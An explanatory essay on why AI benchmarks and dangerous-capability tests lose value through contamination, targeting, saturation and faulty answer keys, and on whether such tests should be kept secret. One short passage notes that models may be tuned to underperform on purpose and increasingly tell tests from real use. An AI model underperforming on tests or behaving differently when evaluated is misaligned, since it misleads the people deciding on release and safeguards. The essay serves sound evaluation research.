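# How long public AI benchmarks stay useful, and whether dangerous-capability tests should be secret

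## Benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests and how a test loses value

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and governments use them to judge what the model can do. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and answers. Within a year or two, the best models often score so close together on a benchmark that it no longer separates them.

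A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests also lose value over time. Publishing one may spoil it or give attackers useful material, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking the results. Researchers and governments disagree about how much to keep secret, and part of that disagreement is about facts: what makes tests lose value, how fast this happens, and whether secrecy helps.

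### From a question to a score

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes the steps in *Why benchmarking is hard*. The evaluator first places the question and its four options inside a template of standing instructions. In one of OpenAI's templates, the instructions are to think step by step and finish with a line that gives the letter of the answer. The evaluator also chooses a temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model writes its reply, and a short program searches the text for the letter. The score is the share of questions on which the letter matches the answer key, so one question moves it by about half a percentage point.

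Even here, evaluators make different choices. Epoch AI ran an open model, gpt-oss, with several templates and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It found that the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score near 77% is about three points.

The choices matter more when the model works as an agent, writing and running code or searching the web over many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to a computer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, graded by running tests on the model's code. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, since some hosts cut answers short or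 return errors.

### When the score feeds a decision

Dangerous-capability tests work in much the same way as benchmarks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a script checks whether the text is correct. A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack.

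A GPQA-Diamond score is used to compare models, while a dangerous-capability result helps a developer decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. A committee of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision.

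Scores can change such decisions quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity, which its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A few days of internal testing had a larger effect the following summer. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did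 not yet meet them.

Much of dangerous-capability testing relies on findings that an ability could not be ruled out, which are weaker than findings that a model has it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The AI company Anthropic used to make a similar distinction, sorting its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A model that fails a good rule-out test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, while passing a rule-in test is strong evidence that the model has it.

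Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to several outside evaluators, including government organizations, and used their findings in its own risk assessment, according to the model's 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model).

### Four ways a test loses value

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on text gathered from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy items are more likely to turn up word for word in training data than hard ones that specialists wrote in controlled settings.

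A hypothetical example shows how much leaked questions can raise a score. Suppose a benchmark has 300 questions with four options each, and a model can work out 180 of them. It guesses at random on the other 120 and gets about 30 right, for a score of 210, or 70%. Now suppose a random 100 of the questions leak into the training data of the next version, which is otherwise no more able. The new version gets all 100 leaked questions right and still scores 70% on the other 200, which brings its total to 240, or 80%. On a fresh set of questions, it would score 70% again. A ten-point gain is large but plausible. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that when researchers tested models on a newly written equivalent of GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, some scored up to 8% lower than on the original.

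Targeting means choosing or training models to score well on a benchmark, whether or not the models have seen its questions. The developer of the model at 70% could keep every benchmark question out of the training data and instead train the model on thousands of imitation questions in the same style, in which the right option tends to be the longest. The model would still be able to work out only 180 questions. On the other 120, picking the longest option would be right half the time instead of a quarter of the time, giving 60 correct answers instead of 30. The total would again be 240, or 80%.

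Real models do rely on such cues. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a finding that reordering the answer options could cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by up to 13%. Targeting can also happen without special training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "adaptive overfitting", in which a developer repeatedly tests versions of a model on a benchmark and adjusts the settings in response. Information about the benchmark then reaches the model through the developer's decisions, even though no question enters the training data.

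Even when scores rise because models have learned the task, a benchmark stops being useful for comparing them once it is saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be statistically meaningful. On a 198-question test, models at 98% and 97% are about two questions apart, which is well within chance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who built a statistical index of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, stress that saturation is not bad in itself, because if the test was valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task. They use "stagnation" for top models that cluster well below the ceiling, where a later advance may spread them out again. Contamination and targeting can also push scores to the ceiling, so saturation alone does not show why the scores are high.

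The last way a test loses value is through faults in the test itself. An answer key may be wrong, a question may be ambiguous, or a scoring program may reject good work. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected working code. Faults can also raise scores. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the answers online. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with perfect understanding should score about 95%, and a score well above that suggests that the model has learned the errors.

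New questions can partly distinguish these cases. A contaminated model's score drops on any fresh set. The targeted model in the example would keep its 80% on fresh questions from the same writers, because those questions would contain the same hint, and would score lower only on a test that other people had built differently. A model that has mastered the task should keep its score on both. Keeping questions secret therefore counters contamination directly but does much less to counter targeting.

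Writers on benchmarks usually group contamination and targeting under Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a paper on monetary policy for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies that paper as the first reference to the law. He claimed that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings: ring sales may predict births, but a government would not reduce births by restricting the sale of rings. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the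 law to AI, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it was built to detect, and that optimizing for the score weakens this correlation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats saturation as an example of Goodhart's law. That goes too far when models have mastered the task, because their scores and ability have risen together and the test is just too easy to measure further gains. The paper is more convincing on MMLU, where many leading models ended up scoring in the high 80s. It leaves open whether they had converged in real ability or had all optimized for the same target.

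### Errors in both directions

On an ordinary benchmark, these faults mostly flatter the model. On a dangerous-capability test they can produce two opposite mistakes.

A contaminated test overstates danger. People who solve capture-the-flag exercises often publish their solutions, and a model trained on them may score well without being able to break into anything new. Its developer might then delay a useful product or restrict it unnecessarily. But some memorized knowledge is dangerous in itself, because a model that can recite a correct laboratory protocol can pass it on to a user. Contamination is most misleading where the harm depends on solving new problems, such as attacking an unfamiliar network.

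A saturated test can no longer show that a model is safe. Rule-out tests work because a model without the dangerous ability should fail them. Once every new model passes, the test cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better than the last one from one that is far more dangerous, and the developer loses its easiest source of reassurance. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Mythos Preview, which saturated many of its "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". The company relied instead on trends in performance, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective. A later model, Mythos 5.1, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, on a test that the company said "appears saturated".

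Low scores can mislead too. A broken test environment may make a task impossible, and a developer could tune a model to do badly on purpose. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

### What a tester can keep secret

The argument over secrecy is clearer when it separates a test's content, design and results, any of which a tester might hide. Content is the questions or tasks, the answer key and the scoring code. Design covers what the test is meant to measure, how its makers built it, and the evidence that its scores support the claims made about them. Results are the scores and sometimes the full record of what the model did. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes content from design in this way.

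The effects of secrecy depend on whether it covers a test's content, design or results. Keeping the content secret makes it harder to train on the test and keeps any hazardous material in the questions away from attackers. Keeping the design secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the test measures what its makers claim. Keeping the results secret prevents the public from learning which models are dangerous, including people looking for a dangerous model.

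A private test is one whose content is not published, though its design and results may be. For the SAT, the American college admissions exam, the College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes the specifications and validation studies. A classified test is one that a state keeps secret under its national-security rules. In June 2026, a US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models.

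The main positions differ over whether to hide a test's content, design or results. Supporters of full openness would publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Truong and colleagues would hide the content and publish the design. A classified process can hide all three. The executive order has agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish any.

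## How long well-known benchmarks have lasted

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, was used in a yearly computer-vision contest from 2010 to 2017. Programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The winner's guesses included the right answer 72% of the time in the first year and 98% in the last, after which the organizers ended the contest. Few language benchmarks have lasted that long. The last column of the table shows roughly how long each benchmark could distinguish between the leading models, which is partly a matter of judgment.

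| Benchmark | Launch | Best score near launch | Later best score | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (objects in photographs) | 2010 | 72% | 98% in 2017 | 7 years |
| GLUE (English comprehension) | 2018 | about 70 | above the human score of 87 in mid-2019 | about 1 year |
| SuperGLUE (harder successor to GLUE) | 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 in January 2021 (human score: 89.8) | under 2 years |
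| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 2020 | 44% | above 88% | 3 to 4 years |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 2021 | 29% | 92% in mid-2024 | about 3 years |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% in late 2025 | about 2 years |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | November 2024 | under 2% | approaching saturation | 1 to 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | January 2025 | under 10% | at least 46.9% in 2026 | not saturated in late 2025 |
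| METR's time-horizon suite (software tasks) | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | about 12 hours in February 2026 | about 1 year |
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | October 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% in November 2026 | still separates models |

Two of the later scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026), which reports scores above 88% for frontier models on MMLU and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best score on Humanity's Last Exam is probably higher now. The estimate for FrontierMath comes from an Epoch AI podcast, whose host said that one or two years is a good run for a benchmark and that most last only months. Benchmarks become well known partly by lasting, so a list of famous ones makes the typical lifetime look longer than it is.

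Benchmark lifetimes have not shrunk steadily. GLUE stopped being useful after about a year, well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while GPQA lasted twice as long in a period of much faster progress. The difficulty of the questions at launch greatly affects how long a benchmark lasts. The first top models on GLUE already scored about 70, against a human score of 87, while models initially scored near zero on FrontierMath.

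Scores have recently risen fastest on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 20-point gap makes a benchmark very useful for comparing leading models. But the best score was 2.5% 13 months earlier, and another rise of the same size would take the best score above 80%.

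SWE-bench Verified is missing from the table because it lost its standing mainly through faulty tests and leaked problems.

### GPQA and the price of a long life

Paid experts wrote the questions for GPQA, and other paid experts tested them. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that specialists tried each other's questions, which made it possible to check that a chemistry question was hard even for a physicist. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on the Diamond set in November 2023.

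GPQA remained useful after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and immediately saturated some mathematics benchmarks. GPQA scores jumped too, but still had room to rise. Burnham dates the benchmark's real saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after launch.

Others could reasonably pick an earlier date. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the five best models on GPQA-Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. That gap is about ten of the 198 questions, too few to rank the models with confidence, although all five still had room to improve. By May 2026 saturation was harder to dispute, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated".

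The same article argues that the whole recipe behind GPQA is obsolete: text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can solve within several hours. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features, for example by using pictures. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the top models got about 40% right. Another option is to pose problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, as Epoch AI does in FrontierMath: Open Problems. All these alternatives take more time or money than the old recipe.

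Putting more effort into a benchmark does not guarantee that it will last longer, because progress comes in jumps. Earlier models had scored below 40% on GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of a long text. Claude Mythos scored 80%, according to Epoch AI, leaving much less room for later models to improve.

A benchmark can even start to lose its difficulty during development. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and the testing organization METR developed, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, expected it to be very hard, yet models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. They rebuilt one text-formatting program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed, with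 little confidence, that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

Burnham still thinks such a benchmark is worth having, because people learn something specific about what models can do from a perfect score on release. That is a fair argument for using it to describe progress, but it does little to help a developer who needs a test that a safe model would fail.

### How METR's suite ran out of hard tasks

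METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, scores models in hours of human work instead of percentages. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it assembled 170 tasks and had people and AI agents attempt them. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and records how long they take on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to extreme values. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon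 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

METR's method requires plenty of tasks that the best model cannot do. If a model solves nearly everything up to the longest task in the suite, the curve must cross 50% somewhere beyond that point, but the data barely constrain where. Horizons of 15 and 50 hours may then fit almost equally well.

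These were already scarce eight months after launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* noted that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that frontier models could complete many of them. At the end of January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty about recent models, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger suite as "now nearly saturated".

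For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval runs from less than one working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, points to another source of noise, which is that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

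The choice of statistical method also affected the results, though by less. A METR note from March 2026 estimated that counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%. The same change would perhaps raise the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, by about 20%.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This could have been predicted with simple arithmetic. The best model at the suite's launch had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and 16 hours is a little more than four doublings away. At one doubling every four months, the suite would have lasted about 17 months, but it lasted less than 14, even with the extra tasks.

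METR had no suite that could measure the newest models, so it had to rely on more limited evidence. In September 2026 it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, an ability that developers and outside evaluators watch because it could speed up AI progress. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

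METR published its replacement measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on these tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months.

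The extra range makes the measurements somewhat less reliable. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most of the original tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work. Models may also soon exceed the new range. If a suite can measure up to eight times the best model's current horizon, three doublings would reach its limit, which would take less than 11 months at the new rate.

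METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models still fail at them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have room to improve on such tasks, but people must grade them and METR has only a few, so they serve more as case studies than as a scale for measuring new models.

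### A count across 60 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in AI* (2022), by Ott and colleagues, was the first large attempt to go beyond individual cases. It traced results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language and found that many moved quickly toward saturation, with scores on popular tests tending to rise fast after release and then flatten. Ott and colleagues did not define saturation numerically or analyze its causes, and Akhtar and colleagues set out to do both.

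Akhtar and colleagues began with the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old.

Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the size of gap that chance could produce. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and N for the number of questions that the formula counts. The standard error of the gap is

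SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / N]

and the index follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high saturation in 14 of those.

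For N, the study uses the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question benchmark counts as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full numbers the largest ones would have almost no measured noise and would hardly ever look saturated.

This choice can change a benchmark's rating from very high saturation to low. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 90%. The formula's numerator is 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.164. Dividing by 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. The two-point gap is 0.23 standard errors, so R is 0.23 and the index is about 0.95, which is very high saturation. Dividing by 500 instead reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, which raises R to 1.11 and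 lowers the index to about 0.29, or low saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to this setting. The ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category when all questions counted. They do not give a new total to replace the 29.

The formula does limit that total. Counting every question multiplies R² by the square root of the number of questions, which pushes any benchmark with an index between 0.7 and 0.9 below 0.7 if it has at least 12 questions. Fifteen of the 29 were in that range, so at most 14 could remain, and each would need an original index very close to 1. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14. LiveBench, which its makers update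 regularly, would fall from 0.99 to about 0.70, roughly at the threshold.

These labels do not show that most of the 29 benchmarks are still useful. In the 500-question example, the gap is 1.11 standard errors, well below the usual threshold for statistical significance of 1.96, so a benchmark labeled "low" still cannot separate its leading models. A simpler check is to count every question and see whether the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. MATH-500 and LiveBench fail, at about 1.4 and 0.6. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that the study puts in the high category, passes at about 2.9, and Humanity's Last Exam passes at about 8.7.

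Even this check is approximate. Models often miss the same questions, so the real noise in the gap between their scores may be smaller than the formula estimates. Differences in prompts and scaffolds also add noise, which more questions would not remove. The study's ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than its claim that nearly half are saturated.

The count also combines two conditions that the study defines separately, stagnation and a finished task. The index treats the best observed score as the limit, so it is high whenever the leading models' scores are close together, whether those scores are high or low. LiveBench's leading models score about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation rather than a finished task.

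### Age, size and who writes the questions

Older benchmarks are slightly more likely to be saturated, as we would expect if benchmarks wear out with use. Akhtar and colleagues classed 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but the difference is not statistically significant. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The study's discussion emphasizes age heavily, but the raw comparison supports a more cautious reading.

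The selection of benchmarks could hide a stronger trend. A test generally had to appear in at least five recent developer reports to enter the study, and developers have little reason to keep reporting results that no longer provide useful information about their models. The study may therefore have excluded many old, saturated tests. The data are also a snapshot, so they cannot show whether a saturated five-year-old benchmark reached that point last year or in its first six months. The figure for young benchmarks is more informative here because it implies that many stop separating the leading models within two years, although the exact share depends on the disputed formula.

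Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but this link was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than open-ended ones. The study also found no clear difference between public and private tests, although only four of the 60 were private.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is defined. More questions mean a smaller standard error and so a higher R for the same gap in scores. Larger tests are still better at separating close models. A two-point lead means little on 200 questions but would usually be real on 5,000. Adding questions does not help once every model gets nearly all of them right, so size can extend a benchmark's life only while some questions remain hard.

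Akhtar and colleagues also found signs that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from many online workers. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which explains some of the difference, but the expert-written ones also held up better at comparable ages. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, both remained unsaturated after years of use.

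GPQA's two years fit that finding. The likely reason is that experts can write questions that are hard at launch, though the study cannot separate this from the care they take in checking answers. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 20 months older on average. Expert-written benchmarks can still saturate. The best score on MATH-500, which the study also lists as expert-written, rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 99.2%.

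## The case for publishing tests in full

Supporters of full publication accept that public tests become less useful over time. They would still release the questions, answer key, scoring code and models' replies, because outsiders cannot check a score without them. Truong and colleagues, who favor secret questions, fairly describe this side's concern that any hidden part of a test may conceal bias and that hiding it favors people with privileged access.

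### HELM and the open hacking tests

Stanford University's HELM is the best-known example of a benchmark published in full. Percy Liang and colleagues introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), when companies were quickly building products on language models that outsiders knew little about. HELM covers 42 scenarios, such as summarization and question answering, and seven metrics, including fairness and robustness. Its makers publish the prompts, the scoring scripts and the raw replies, so a reader who doubts a score can look up what the model wrote. "Transparency begets trust and standards," they wrote, and they invited others to add scenarios.

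Other university groups have been just as open with tests of hacking ability. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. Each task comes with a script that solves it, so anyone can confirm that the task is possible. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours per task. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

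*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. An agent receives the source code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The scoring program runs this input on the software from before and after the fix, and the agent succeeds if only the earlier version crashes.

Governments publish tests too. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect Evals, an open library of ready-made tests that run on its free Inspect software. But Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the institute had not released its own hacking exercises, so other groups could not readily run them.

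Zhang and colleagues knew that attackers might use Cybench and explained why they released it anyway. They wrote that publishing code does not guarantee that others can repeat a result, but that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". They also argued that governments were preparing to regulate AI with little systematic evidence, and that an open test would supply some. They compared their agent to Metasploit, a free tool that companies use to attack their own systems, and judged that Metasploit's benefits far outweigh the risk of criminals using it too. Finally, they argued that other groups had already released similar agents and tests, so one more would add little danger.

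Part of this argument relied on the models being weak. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the risk was limited because agents could not yet complete difficult tasks, and the best model at the time solved only 17.5% of Cybench. They expected this to change, and it has. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The paper's points about reproducibility and evidence for regulators do not depend on weak models, and are if anything stronger now that more is at stake.

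### Shared goals, defenders and small laboratories

Open tests also give researchers common goals. Anthropic has reported CyberGym scores for its Claude models, and so have the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM. These companies are unlikely to share their private tests with each other. A common test can also reveal a gap that the whole field might work on. Wang and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained specifically for SWE-bench, and none solved more than 2% of CyberGym. The models' skill at fixing ordinary bugs evidently did not help them trigger security flaws.

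While attempting the CyberGym tasks, agents accidentally triggered nine unreported flaws that had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. Wang and colleagues then had agents search 431 projects, found 25 more flaws, and reported all 34 to the projects' maintainers. A secret test could have led to the same reports, but publishing the test also lets any maintainer repeat the search with a newer model.

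The argument that open tests help small laboratories and poorer countries rests mostly on permission and cost. Anyone can download an open test, but using a private one requires its owner's cooperation. In 2025, running all of CyberGym on a leading model cost about $3,000 with extended reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues also provide a random subset of 300 tasks, which would cost about $600 at the same rate. Many universities and government agencies could afford that.

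A laboratory that has the test may still lack access to the model, though. HELM relied on Stanford's relationships with developers to cover all the models it was meant to evaluate. A laboratory without such contacts can test any model that is on sale or free to download, but it can't test one that a developer is still deciding whether to release, which is often the most important kind to test for dangerous capabilities.

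People who work in other languages can also find faults that a test's authors would have trouble seeing. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centric model, audited 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share reached 18.2% on one medical test. About half of the removed questions had a wrong answer in the key.

### Errors that outsiders found

MMLU has had the most thorough checking. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, based on 14 experts rechecking part of the benchmark by hand. Leading models score above 88% on MMLU, so if they are marked wrong on every faulty question, those questions account for more than half of their apparent mistakes.

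Other researchers could then check the experts. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections with the experts' on 100 questions. They differed on one, where an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Researchers were still finding errors in MMLU in December 2026. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on at least 63 of these, including 29 that the experts' review had not covered. But this method caught only 34 of 85 wrong keys that the experts had already corrected.

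The faults in Humanity's Last Exam are much more extensive. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, their own staff and AI models. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose models are tested on this exam, so the company benefits if people blame the exam for low scores. But they released their verdict on each question, so a skeptic can check any of them.

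Scoring programs, like answer keys, can be faulty. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 152 questions from three benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to fail every attempt. They found that the model was wrong on only four. In one problem, about a rope tied around three balls of weight P, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), while the key gave √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 gives the second, but the scoring program gave the model zero.

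The physicists dropped 57 of the 300 questions in their samples, or 19%, as faulty. The true share could be higher, because they checked only the 152 questions that the model seemed to get wrong. The model really failed only four of those, but the other 97% were not all faulty questions, since in most cases the scoring program had rejected a correct answer.

Publishing models' answers makes it easier to find such faults in bulk. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assumed that models with high overall scores should do better on any sound question than models with low ones. If the strong models miss a question and the weak ones get it right, the answer key may well be wrong. The researchers searched nine benchmarks for such patterns and sent the most suspicious questions to experts, who confirmed that up to 84% of them were faulty.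 The search needed each model's result on each question, which the researchers got from HELM. Truong also led the paper that argues for keeping questions secret.

A few bad questions can greatly change a model's ranking. *Fantastic Bugs* reports that between 5% and 9% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before an earlier team corrected them and second from the top afterward. This is probably because strong models get nearly all the valid questions right, so their order depends heavily on how often they happen to match wrong answers in the key.

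### Faults in tests with hidden answers

Ansari and colleagues also tried to audit CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, but could not get its official answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 of the problems but does not say which ones the model got right. The physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the problems and scored the model at 82.6% before changing the wording of any question.

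The choice of problems cannot explain this gap. Even if the model failed all 14 problems that the physicists left out, it would score about 66% on the full set, twice the official figure. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official scoring is wrong, which would fit what they found on other benchmarks. The physicists' own answers could also be wrong. Comparing the two answer keys would probably settle the matter, but outsiders cannot do that.

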